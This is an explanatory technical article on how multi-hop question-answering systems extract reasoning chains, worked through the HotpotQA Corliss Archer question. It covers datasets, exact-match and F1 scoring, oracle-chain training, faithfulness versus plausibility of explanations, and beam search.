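# Reasoning chains in question answering: how they are extracted and whether they explain the answer

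## Multi-hop questions, reasoning chains and faithfulness

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that need facts from two or more places in a text. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines the number of hops as the number of contexts a reader has to draw on, regardless of how many inferences the reader makes within each.

Some systems for this task first use one model, the extractor, to select a short sequence of sentences called a reasoning chain, and then use another, the answer model, to produce the answer. *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (Chen, Lin and Durrett, 2019) defines a chain as a sequence of sentences that logically connects the question to a fact relevant to the answer. Neighbouring sentences should share a person, an event or some other link that a human reader could follow. Anyone can read a chain and check whether the answer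 follows from it, but it is much harder to find out whether the answer model reached its answer that way.

### A worked question

HotpotQA, a large collection of multi-hop questions, includes this one: which government position did the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell" hold? The expected answer is Chief of Protocol. *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) reprints the ten paragraphs that come with the question. HotpotQA's annotators marked three sentences in them as necessary:

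1. From the paragraph on the film: "Kiss and Tell" is an American comedy from 1945, with Shirley Temple, aged 17 at the time, in the role of Corliss Archer.
2. From the paragraph on Shirley Temple Black: she was an American actress, businesswoman and diplomat, and Hollywood's top box-office draw as a child.
3. The next sentence of the same paragraph: as an adult she represented the United States as ambassador in Ghana and Czechoslovakia, and she was also the country's Chief of Protocol.

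A reader starts from the film, finds Temple's name in sentence 1 and uses it to find the paragraph about her. Researchers call Temple the bridge entity. Her name is not in the question, but she is the only link between the film and a government post. Sentence 2 adds no fact needed for the answer, but it identifies the "she" in sentence 3. A two-hop question can therefore have a three-sentence chain.

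Eight of the ten paragraphs are distractors, retrieved for HotpotQA because they share words with the question. One is about Janet Waldo, who voiced Corliss Archer on the radio. Others describe British and Indian government offices, and one describes "A Kiss for Corliss", the 1949 sequel, which also stars Temple. Chen and colleagues point out that a reader could start from the sequel, infer that Temple presumably played Corliss in the first film too, and go on from there to her government post. They accept this chain but call it less justified.

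### Four datasets

Most work on reasoning chains uses one or more of four datasets, all built on Wikipedia. The datasets have different annotations, which limit what researchers can test with each one.

**WikiHop**, introduced in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017), contains 51,318 multiple-choice questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each question is a fact with a blank, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai. The chain of facts leading to the answer spans at most three documents (the gardens are in Mumbai, and Mumbai is in India). Nobody marked supporting sentences, but annotators judged whether the answer follows from the documents for part of the data.

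*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions written by crowd workers, each about a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs, so the intended number of hops is two. The workers also marked the sentences needed for the answer, called supporting facts, as an unordered set.

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced **2WikiMultiHopQA**, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates. Most questions have two hops, but some have four, such as those asking which of two films has the older director. Each question comes with supporting sentences and evidence triples, such as (John Cecil the 7th Earl, father, John Cecil the 6th Earl). Together, the triples trace the path from question to answer.

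**MuSiQue.** In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined single-hop questions from older datasets into 24,814 answerable questions of two to four hops, and filtered them to make shortcuts harder. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, its sub-questions and their answers, and one supporting paragraph per hop. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes that MuSiQue has no sentence-level annotation.

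Researchers were still using all four in 2026: WikiHop in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), 2WikiMultiHopQA in *ConRAG* (2026), MuSiQue in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026). The Corliss Archer question itself is the main example of Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*

Ho and colleagues object that finding supporting facts is only a yes-or-no decision about each sentence, and that it can't measure reasoning. Their baseline model's results support this to some extent. It scored about 65 out of 100 on finding the supporting sentences and about 15 on producing the triples that connect them. Part of that gap arises because Wikidata often has several names for one person and the scoring accepts only one. But people under the same scoring reached nearly 79 on the triples when the best of three attempts counted, so the naming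 problem can't explain most of the gap.

### Exact match and F1

Those scores are F1 scores. The usual definitions of exact match and F1 for answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset whose questions are each about a single passage. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for overlap by treating the two answers as bags of words and computing precision P (the share of the system's words that occur in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer). The F1 for each question is 2PR / (P + R), and the reported score is the average over all questions.

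With "Chief of Protocol" as the reference, four possible answers score as follows.

| System's answer | Exact match | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of Protocol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chief of Protocol of the United States | 0 | 3/6 | 3/3 | 0.67 |
| Chief of Staff | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| ambassador to Ghana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long version of the right answer and a wrong answer get the same F1. The last answer is true of Temple but scores zero. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports "Chief of Staff" as a model's actual reply to this question. The experimenters abandoned string matching, partly because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and had a language model grade the replies. Over thousands of questions such scoring errors partly cancel out, but a difference of about a point between two systems is weak evidence that one is better.

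Yang and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to supporting facts, counting sentences instead of words. For the Corliss Archer question, for example, the summarization model in *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* picked sentence 2 above and the opening sentence on the sequel. One of these two picks is among the three marked sentences (P = 1/2, R = 1/3), so F1 is 0.4. Yang and colleagues also define a joint F1. They multiply the answer's precision by the supporting facts' precision, do the same with recall, and combine the two products as before. A system that paired this selection with a perfect answer would have a joint F1 of only 0.4.

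### Where the chain sits in a system

A chain can be the only text the answer model receives, a second output alongside the answer, or a justification that someone looks for after the answer is known. What the chain could explain depends greatly on which of these it is.

Chen and colleagues train an extractor on chains built by rule. It reads all the paragraphs and selects a few sentences as the chain. The answer model, a version of the pretrained language model BERT, receives only the question and these sentences. On HotpotQA it answers yes or no or copies a stretch of its input, so if the extractor leaves out sentence 3, the answer model can't copy "Chief of Protocol". The design guarantees only that no unselected sentence reached the answer model. The answer model may still not have used half of its input, and the extractor, which read every paragraph, may have determined the answer by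 selecting sentences that mention only one government post.

Yang and colleagues' baseline for HotpotQA produces its supporting facts alongside the answer. A single network reads all ten paragraphs. One part locates the answer, another gives every sentence a probability of being a supporting fact, and the two parts share their lower layers. Training the network on supporting facts as well as answers raised answer F1 from 56.2 to 58.3, so the two parts do influence each other in training. But the part that locates the answer is not restricted to the sentences that the other part selects. The network could also mark all three Temple sentences and take its answer from sentence 3 alone.

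*Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) starts from a question and its correct answer, uses both to search a corpus of 17 million sentences, and looks for two sentences that jointly support the answer. If the question is what can cause a forest fire and the answer is "static electricity", a good result is that static electricity can cause sparks and that sparks can start a forest fire. Such a chain may be an excellent reason to believe the answer, and a student might learn more from it than from a network's internal processing. But it can't explain how a model reached the answer, because no answer model takes part in the procedure.

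### Validity, plausibility and faithfulness

People might want at least three things from a reasoning chain, and those who praise a chain often don't say which they mean.

Jhamtani and Clark call a chain of sentences valid if it entails the conclusion, which is the question and answer rewritten as a statement. They leave entailment to human judgement, so a chain is valid if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion from it. Connected sentences are much easier to find than valid chains. Their search procedure used word overlap to assemble 98,780 two-sentence chains, all for correct answers, and crowd workers judged only about 26% of them valid.

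*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard treatment of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose a system answers "Chief of Protocol" and displays sentences 1 to 3. The chain is valid and most readers will find it convincing, but it may still be unfaithful. Temple is the only named person in the ten paragraphs who held a government post; the other posts appear in paragraphs about the posts themselves. A model could therefore get the right answer by looking for a woman who held office, without using Corliss Archer or the film. If the model did that, sentence 1 played no part in producing the answer. Sentence 3 alone would be the more faithful explanation,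 but it would not convince readers because it mentions neither the film nor the role.

Many readers would accept the chain that goes through the sequel, but its validity is doubtful. Starring in a sequel does not entail having played the same part in the original, and more than one performer played this part. Waldo played it on the radio, and a document quoted in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits Robin Morgan with it in a 1956 television broadcast of "Kiss and Tell". The chain is borderline by Jhamtani and Clark's test of what a person would reasonably conclude, and it fails under strict entailment, although Chen and colleagues call it valid.

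A chain can also be faithful but invalid. The model that answered "Chief of Staff" first named Temple as the actress and then gave the wrong post. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* includes a similar case, in which a model with a search tool retrieves the sentence about Temple playing Corliss Archer but answers "Secretary of State". Neither answer follows from the HotpotQA paragraphs, but each model may have identified the right woman and then guessed her office. If so, its written chain is accurate and useful, because it shows where the reasoning went wrong. The written steps alone can't establish whether that happened.

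Jacovi and Goldberg respond to this last difficulty with strict rules. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. The second is that human-made labels should not be the standard, because they record what a person thinks the model ought to have used. Under the second rule, supporting-fact F1 cannot measure faithfulness, though it may be useful for other purposes. They also reject the argument that an explanation must be faithful because it helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the system and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it decides.

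Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They also treat a designer's assurance that a model is "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test like any other. It is a tempting claim to make about a system whose answer model receives only the chain as input.

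### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if faithfulness is a yes-or-no property, explanations will nearly always be judged unfaithful. An explanation approximates the process it explains and so loses information, which means the two must differ on some inputs. Anyone who searches for such an input can expect to find one, and by 2020 many papers had done so, each showing that some method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this line of work will keep reaching the same verdict without establishing which methods are good enough to use. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and under what conditions. They would grade faithfulness across models and tasks, since a method might be dependable for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, and also across inputs, since it might be dependable for only some kinds of question.

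The argument seems right as applied to chains. Three sentences can't record everything a network with hundreds of millions of parameters did, and it would be odd to reject them for that reason. Meng and colleagues report something close to a case of partial faithfulness. After removing questions that the models could answer without all the documents, they split two-hop questions into their parts (who portrayed Corliss Archer, and what post did Shirley Temple hold?). They then put the whole question and each part separately to Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. With everything in English, the model failed the first part but got the second right for 7% of the whole questions it answered correctly. The figure was 33% when the questions were in Chinese and at least one document was in another language.

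So in those cases the model appears not to have first identified Temple and then looked up her post. But when Meng and colleagues erased parts of the input and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, the first-hop document still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. The model depended on the text about the film even where it couldn't name the actress when asked. An explanation that listed the two documents would therefore be roughly right about what the answer depended on, though a step-by-step explanation might misdescribe how the model reached it. However, failing a sub-question in a separate run doesn't prove that the model never worked out the name while answering the full question.

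Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact form of the scale as an open problem. They identify three assumptions behind existing tests: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning on them is similar, and that different parts of the input contribute independently to the result. They endorse none of these outright. The independence assumption is especially awkward for multi-hop questions, where sentence 3 is supposed to matter only because sentence 1 points to Temple.

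Grading faithfulness by degree also has a risk that a yes-or-no standard doesn't, because a high average can hide the cases that matter most. For instance, a system's chains may be faithful on easy questions and unfaithful on the ones it gets wrong. The judge has one defendant to consider and can do little with an average. Jacovi and Goldberg's second scale, which covers faithfulness across inputs, is meant to address this problem, but it helps only if someone can establish in advance which kinds of question have trustworthy chains.

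## Training a model to extract chains without annotated examples

Whether a chain is trustworthy depends partly on the examples used to train the extractor, because they affect what it learns to select. Neither WikiHop nor HotpotQA includes ordered chains, so Chen and colleagues use a rule that builds a chain for every training question using the known answer. The extractor learns to reproduce these oracle chains, but at test time it has only the question and the text.

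### Building the oracle chain

The rule turns the text into a graph whose nodes are the sentences and the question. An off-the-shelf program finds the entities (people, places and organisations) named in each sentence. Two sentences are connected by an edge if they share an entity or belong to the same paragraph. The paragraph edges help when a sentence uses a pronoun instead of a name. Sentence 3 in the Corliss Archer example refers to Temple only as "she", but it is next to a sentence that names her. Chen and colleagues do not use a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, because such systems often add false links. They also drop any entity that occurs more than five times across the sentences. Most of these are names like "U.S.", which would connect unrelated sentences.

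An exhaustive search then collects every path from the question to the answer. In the Corliss Archer example, one path links the question to sentence 1 through the film's title, sentence 1 to sentence 2 through Temple's name, and sentence 2 to sentence 3 because they are in the same paragraph. Sentence 3 contains the answer, "Chief of Protocol". Another path goes through the sequel. Chen and colleagues tried choosing the shortest path and choosing the path whose sentences overlap most with the question, measured by the word-overlap score Rouge-F1. They expected question overlap to favour chains that cover every part of the question. Question overlap is little use on WikiHop, where a question is a string such as "place_of_birth gregorio di cecco", so they use the shortest path there.

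On HotpotQA's development questions, both criteria produce a chain containing the answer 93.6% of the time. Most of the remaining cases are presumably yes-or-no questions, whose answers don't appear in the text. The shortest-path chains average 1.6 sentences and the question-overlap chains 1.9, compared with 2.4 for the annotated supporting facts. Many of the shortest-path chains must therefore be a single sentence, even though the crowd workers wrote each question about a pair of paragraphs. The shortest-path chains have an F1 of 58.5 when scored against the supporting facts, and the question-overlap chains 63.9.

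### How the extractor picks sentences

The extractor first uses BERT to turn each sentence into a vector. Chen and colleagues join the question to one paragraph at a time and run BERT on the pair, which gives a vector for every word. They then build each sentence's vector by taking the largest value in each dimension across the sentence's words (max-pooling). Running BERT on the whole text at once would take far more computation, since the text can be thousands of words long. But encoding paragraphs separately means that BERT never processes two of them together. When it encodes the paragraph about Temple, its input includes the question but not the sentence about her playing Corliss Archer.

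Any connection between paragraphs therefore has to come from the other part of the extractor, a pointer network, which outputs positions in its input instead of words. This one is an LSTM, a network that carries a hidden state from step to step. The state starts as a pooled vector for the question and changes with each sentence picked. At step t the network scores every sentence i by combining its vector sᵢ with the current state hₜ₋₁, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

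αᵢ = W [hₜ₋₁ ; sᵢ ; hₜ₋₁ ⊙ sᵢ]

P(cₜ = i | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

Here cₜ is the sentence picked at step t, the semicolons join vectors end to end, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and W holds weights learned in training. The formula printed in the paper has the vector of the previously picked sentence in place of sᵢ, which is presumably a mistake, because every candidate would then get the same score.

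After the network picks sentence 1, its state can carry information about Temple, which makes the network more likely to pick a sentence about her next, even if that sentence shares no name with the question. For the Corliss Archer question, the trained extractor picks the sentence about the film, then one that names Temple, then one that refers to her only by a pronoun.

In training, the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the oracle chain's next sentence, with asterisks marking the oracle's choices:

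lossₜ = −log P(cₜ* | c₁*, …, cₜ₋₁*)

At each step, only the sentence in the oracle chain counts as right. If the extractor gives that sentence a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. When the oracle chain goes through the film, an extractor that favours the sequel is penalised in full, even though Chen and colleagues accept the chain through the sequel as valid.

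The earlier sentences in this formula always come from the oracle, so during training the extractor never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it must at test time. A later comparison favours this method despite the mismatch. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, train a passage retriever with much the same stepwise loss and test it on synthetic questions that need three facts from a very long text. With 400,000 candidate passages, a retriever trained on its own earlier picks got the first passage wrong in 10% of cases, compared with under 3% for a matching retriever trained on correct picks. Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning after training on oracle chains, but it did not improve results.

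### Results with a single chain

The table shows results on HotpotQA's development questions when the answer model receives only the extractor's top-ranked chain. In the last row it receives the annotated supporting facts instead.

| Encoder and its input | Oracle used in training | Sentences per chain | Chains containing the answer | Supporting-fact F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole paragraph | Question overlap | 2.0 | 76.3% | 64.5 | 66.0 |
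| BERT, whole paragraph | Shortest path | 1.5 | 74.1% | 56.8 | 65.5 |
| BERT, single sentence | Shortest path | 1.7 | 72.5% | 53.1 | 60.2 |
| BiDAF (an older attention network), whole paragraph | Shortest path | 1.4 | 62.0% | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| None (annotated facts) | None | 2.4 | 100% | 100 | 75.4 |

Encoding whole paragraphs instead of single sentences raises answer F1 by more than five points, though the chains contain the answer only slightly more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extractor without the surrounding text selects distractors, which cause the answer model to make mistakes. The extractor probably also needs the surrounding text to resolve pronouns like the "she" in sentence 3.

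The choice of oracle greatly affects supporting-fact F1 (64.5 against 56.8) but barely affects answer F1 (66.0 against 65.5). The question-overlap chains contain more of what a person would cite, but the answer model does about as well without that extra evidence. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answer scores alone which extractor produced the better explanations. The extractor trained on question overlap also agrees with the annotators slightly more than its own training chains do. That fits Chen and colleagues' view that the oracle doesn't have to be fully reliable, because it is used only for training.

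They also tested whether picking sentences in sequence helps, by comparing it with an unordered variant that scores each sentence on its own and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Both versions learned from shortest-path chains and gave the answer model the same number of sentences, equal to the number in the extractor's five best chains combined. Sequential picking reached an answer F1 of 69.7, compared with 68.3 for the unordered variant. On a harder subset of HotpotQA, the scores were 56.0 and 54.3, and on WikiHop the accuracies were 72.4% and 72.1%.

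Chen and colleagues conclude that modeling sequence explicitly is useful even with a model as strong as BERT. The evidence for this is thin, since the gaps are under two points. The sequential extractor also recovered marked sentences about as well as the unordered one, with a supporting-fact F1 of 63.7 against 63.4 on the full set and 59.2 against 59.4 on the hard subset.

Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*. Their system selects documents first and then sentences within them. On questions with a bridge entity, choosing the two documents jointly instead of separately raised the F1 for supporting sentences from 55.2 to 71.0. Answer F1 rose much less, from 71.6 to 75.7, so the system that chose documents separately often got the right answer but selected the wrong supporting sentences.

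Hu and Ji trained one version of their retriever on a fixed order of passages and another on whichever order was easiest for the model at that point in training. Both versions found exactly the right passages for 90% of HotpotQA questions, and on MuSiQue the version with the free order did slightly better (69% against 67%). Neither comparison shows that a particular order is best. Letting each pick depend on the earlier ones seems to matter more than which passage comes first.

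### What the oracle teaches

The oracle chain comes from the question, the text and the known answer, without any input from the answer model. If Chen and colleagues replaced their answer model with one that ignored its input and relied on parametric knowledge, the oracle chains, the loss and the trained extractor would stay the same. The extractor learns what a chain leading to the answer looks like. This may make its chains plausible, and many will also be valid, but the training does not favour chains that an answer model actually uses.

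A more specific fault of the shortest-path rule is that a system may not need every sentence on the path to find the answer. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Chen and Durrett (2019), whom Chen and colleagues credit with the hard subset, discusses a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. One sentence connects the family to the Oberoi Group, and another puts the Group's head office in Delhi. The second sentence repeats so much of the question's wording that a system can go straight to it. A model that scored every sentence separately found the answer sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick.

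When the answer sentence shares a name with the question, that sentence alone is the shortest path. The loss then penalises the extractor for starting with the sentence a careful reader would need first. Chen and colleagues show a failure of this type, in which the extractor jumps to a sentence containing the answer because of overlapping words and the shared name "South Korean".

A one-sentence chain can still be the more faithful explanation, as sentence 3 alone might be in the Corliss Archer example. If the answer model also skips the bridging sentence, adding that sentence under the question-overlap rule would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Neither oracle can be used to determine whether the model skips it.

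### Answer-derived chains in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept using this kind of supervision after 2019. Xu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploiting Reasoning Chains for Multi-hop Science Question Answering*, build chains from a graph of sentence meanings and use them to train a retriever, again without annotated chains. The shortest-path rule became standard for questions over knowledge graphs, where a chain is a path of triples such as (Mumbai, country, India).

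*Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) describes two problems with relying on shortest paths. If the question is which countries border Spain, one path runs from Spain through the euro to Portugal. It ends at a correct answer but has nothing to do with borders. Shortest paths can also leave out facts that the question needs, for example when the answer is a count.

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, measured how many of the facts, or triples, on shortest paths are needed to answer the question. They had a language model write questions together with the triples needed to answer them, and checked the results by running database queries. One question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct path runs through Gregory's child and grandchild, but Gregory is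 also a saint, so the shortest path is a single triple about Gregory himself. On four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths were needed.

They then trained three retrievers twice, once on shortest paths and once on the facts needed to answer the question. Training on the needed facts raised the share of questions for which the system gave at least one correct answer from 45.3% to 51.8% with the first retriever, from 64.2% to 67.5% with the second and from 75.1% to 78.2% with the third. It made almost no difference on one-hop questions. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that some shortcuts are harmless. For example, if a graph records a village's country directly, the province in between isn't needed.

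These results show that an unreliable oracle is not always good enough for training. Random mistakes in the training chains can cancel out over thousands of questions, but a preference for shortcuts is consistent, so the model learns it.

In *Reward on Path*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to remove this preference while still using only answers as labels. They require a high score only for the whole group of paths to an answer, not for each path, and they penalize each path for any wrong entities it reaches. For example, if a question asks for the nationality of someone's sibling, the person's own nationality may happen to match. Over many such questions, however, the path to the person's own nationality will also lead to wrong countries, whereas the path through the sibling will not.

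They tested the resulting scorer on questions where several paths reach an answer. On ComplexWebQuestions, which has questions of up to four hops, the scorer ranked the annotated path first 71.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ranking paths by how well their endpoints matched the correct answers put the annotated path first only 22.2% of the time, so endpoints are a poor guide to the right path even when the correct answers are known.

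For ordinary text, language models have replaced the sentence graph. *TreeHop* (2025) gives a model the question, the answer and the supporting paragraphs, and asks it for the order of reasoning. Hu and Ji don't use annotations that mark the supporting paragraphs. They give Qwen3-8B the question, the answer and the numbered passages, and it lists the passages needed, starting with the one that leads from the question to an intermediate entity. Its labels include both correct paragraphs for 77% of HotpotQA questions. A retriever trained on these labels found exactly the right pair 88% of the time, compared with 90% with human labels and 65% with no training.

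A language model may well avoid many of the shortcuts that a graph search takes. But it still derives its labels from the text and the answer, without involving the answer model, so the labels record what one language model marks as necessary.

Another approach chooses the chain first and then writes a question for it. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) builds test questions by following Wikipedia links or 2WikiMultiHopQA's evidence triples for three to five hops, having a language model write a question for each path, and automatically discarding questions that name an intermediate entity. The intended chain is then known in advance, but a model can still reach the answer another way or learn only the outward form of a chain. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026), a model trained on questions about contracts learned to end its answers with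 correctly formatted citations, but its score for citing the right evidence stayed below 3%. The low score is less surprising because the model had to answer without being given the contracts.

The shortcut problem also affects search agents, which are language models that issue their own queries and are often trained with reinforcement learning. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded only for its answer gets the full reward even if it never retrieved the supporting facts, and it adds a reward for retrieving them. *S3-R1* (2026) sets the reward to the average of exact match and the share of the correct documents that the agent found. *SEEDS* (2026) uses HotpotQA's annotations to reward opening a bridge document that doesn't contain the answer, and gives no credit for other documents that do contain it.

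*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares rewarding evidence for each intermediate question with rewarding text that matches the final answer. Rewarding intermediate evidence produced the larger gain on multi-hop questions, while rewarding answer matches worked slightly better on single-hop ones. These results are consistent with the answer string being a poor guide to the earlier hops. However, rewards based on annotated evidence require human labels, which Chen and colleagues did not need.

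### Learning from the answer model instead

Zhao and colleagues train without oracle chains, taking the training signal from the answer model. Their system assigns probabilities to sets of sentences and is trained to maximise the total probability of the correct answer, which is the sum over sets of P(set) × P(answer | set). Suppose the answer model gives "Chief of Protocol" a probability of 0.9 from sentences 1 to 3, which are about Temple, and 0.1 from three sentences about British offices. Training then shifts probability towards the Temple sentences because they help this answer model more. The system sums over only the most promising sets because there are too many to try them all.

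On HotpotQA, the smaller version of Zhao and colleagues' system scored 67.1 for supporting sentences and 66.8 for answers. They compare this with 64.5 and 66.0 for Chen and colleagues' system, but those scores are for a single chain. Chen and colleagues had already raised their answer F1 to 70.3 by combining the five best chains.

The method works only if the answer model needs the text. Zhao and colleagues tried two answer models on MultiRC, a multiple-choice dataset with many questions that can be answered with common sense. F1 for supporting sentences was 48.4 with a model that generates its answers and 20.0 with one that classifies the options. They think the classifier could often guess, and a model that can guess provides little signal for training the selector to prefer one set of sentences over another. The objective also doesn't require a complete chain. If sentence 3 alone made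 the answer just as probable, adding sentence 1 wouldn't improve the objective.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets its training signal by removing sentences from the text and measuring how the probability of a statement changes. A language model answers from a long text and cites sentences for each statement. The reward for a citation is log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | text without the cited sentences), so it is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text is not. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the reward is about 2.1. If the model can recall the fact without the text, both probabilities are high and the reward is close to zero whatever the model cites.

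Training on this reward raised the model's citation F1 on HotpotQA questions from 64.1 to 71.5. Unlike an oracle chain, the reward depends on the model's own behavior. But the F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support each statement, and a citation can pass that check without having influenced the model.

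## Choosing among chains with beam search

An extractor that picks sentences one at a time could take the most probable sentence at every step. This method is called greedy search, and an early mistake stays in the chain and affects every later pick. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* measures this effect in a retriever that picks passages greedily and was trained only on chains without mistakes. On MuSiQue, 67% of its next picks were passages it still needed when all its earlier picks were correct, compared with 28% when at least one was wrong. Part of that gap arises because questions that cause early mistakes tend to be harder. But the mistakes themselves also do harm, since deleting the wrong passages from the retriever's input raised its success rate by 11 points.

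Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the B best partial chains at each step instead of only one.

### A beam of two

Suppose an extractor must choose a chain of two sentences. It gives sentence A a probability of 0.5 as the opening and sentence B 0.4, and the other sentences share the remaining 0.1. In the Corliss Archer example, A might be the sentence about Janet Waldo voicing the part on the radio, and B the sentence about the film. A is a likely opening because it names the character, but nothing about a government post follows naturally from it, so its best continuation has a probability of only 0.4. The best continuation of B, a sentence about Temple, has a probability of 0.9.

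Greedy search takes A and then A's best continuation, and ends with a chain whose probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of two works like this:

1. Score every sentence as an opening and keep the best two, A (0.5) and B (0.4).
2. Extend both with every unused sentence and multiply the probabilities. The best extension of A scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the best extension of B scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
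3. Put all the extensions in one list and keep the best two, whichever opening they came from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chains end, and rank the finished chains.

The chain through B has the highest probability, 0.36. No chain with a different opening could score higher, because those openings have a probability of at most 0.1 each. Usually, beam search cannot guarantee that it has found the best chain, which may start with a sentence that ranks third and that a beam of two drops after the first step. But scoring every chain takes far more computation. A text of 40 sentences has 59,280 possible ordered chains of three, whereas a beam of two scores only 194 candidates (40 openings, then 2 × 39 and 2 × 38 extensions).

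Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because long products become too small to store accurately. The ranking stays the same.

Current systems also apply beam search to reasoning steps that a language model writes. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes several possible next steps for each surviving chain, a verifier scores the results, and only the best few chains go on to the next round.

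### Why short chains have an advantage

A probability is at most 1, so adding a sentence to a chain can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. Suppose the search compares sentence 3 of the Corliss Archer example alone, at 0.6, with the full chain of sentences 1 to 3, at 0.8 each. Every pick in the full chain is more probable than the single sentence, but the product is only 0.8³ = 0.51, so the single sentence wins. (The decision to stop has a probability of its own, which this example leaves out.)

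Machine translation has the same problem, since translation programs often build their output word by word with the same kind of search. A wider beam can make it worse because it is better at finding the short outputs that score well (*Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, 2017). *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives an extreme example, a sentence about British women winning a rowing gold medal, for which the model initially ranks the empty translation 622nd. Greedy search discards the empty translation immediately, but a beam wide enough to keep it could return it as the final output.

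A common remedy is to divide the sum of the logarithms by the length of the output, which ranks outputs by the geometric mean of their probabilities. In the example above, the single sentence would then score 0.6 and the full chain 0.8. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) scores chains this way. It splits a question into sub-questions and follows chains of short question-and-answer pairs that a language model has written from the documents. However, the geometric mean ranks chains differently from the plain product only when their lengths differ, and in *PANINI* the chains competing at any step are equally long because the sub-questions fix the number of hops in advance.

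Chen and colleagues' extractor produces chains of different lengths. They mention no correction for length, but there is little sign they needed one, since the extractor's top chains are about as long on average as the oracle chains it learned from.

### Merging the top five chains

Chen and colleagues use a beam of five. They report results on HotpotQA's development questions for two versions. The first uses only the top-ranked chain. The second merges the sentences of all five chains, cuts the result to five sentences, and passes it to the answer model.

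| Input to the answer model | Sentences | Contains the answer | Supporting-fact F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top chain | 2.0 | 76.3% | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Top five chains, merged | 3.2 | 88.1% | 65.6 | 70.3 |

Merging chains closes nearly half the gap between the top chain's answer F1 and the 75.4 that the answer model reaches with the annotated supporting facts. The top chain and the merged chains come from the same search, so comparing them measures the benefit of merging but not how much a beam of five improves on greedy search.

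The merged text is short because the five chains are mostly rearrangements of the same sentences. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why merging the chains still helps: the system doesn't have to choose one chain before the answer model has read the evidence, and some questions need more than one chain. For example, a yes-or-no question comparing the Laleli Mosque with the Esma Sultan Mansion has no bridge entity. The extractor's first chain is one sentence about the mosque and its second is one sentence about the mansion, and the answer model needs both.

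Supporting-fact F1 hardly changes, presumably because merging adds unneeded sentences along with needed ones. The rise from 76.3% to 88.1% matters more to someone who wants an explanation. For at least 12% of the questions, the answer appears in the merged text but not in the top chain. If a system displayed only its top chain, people would see a chain on these questions that the answer model could not have copied the answer from.

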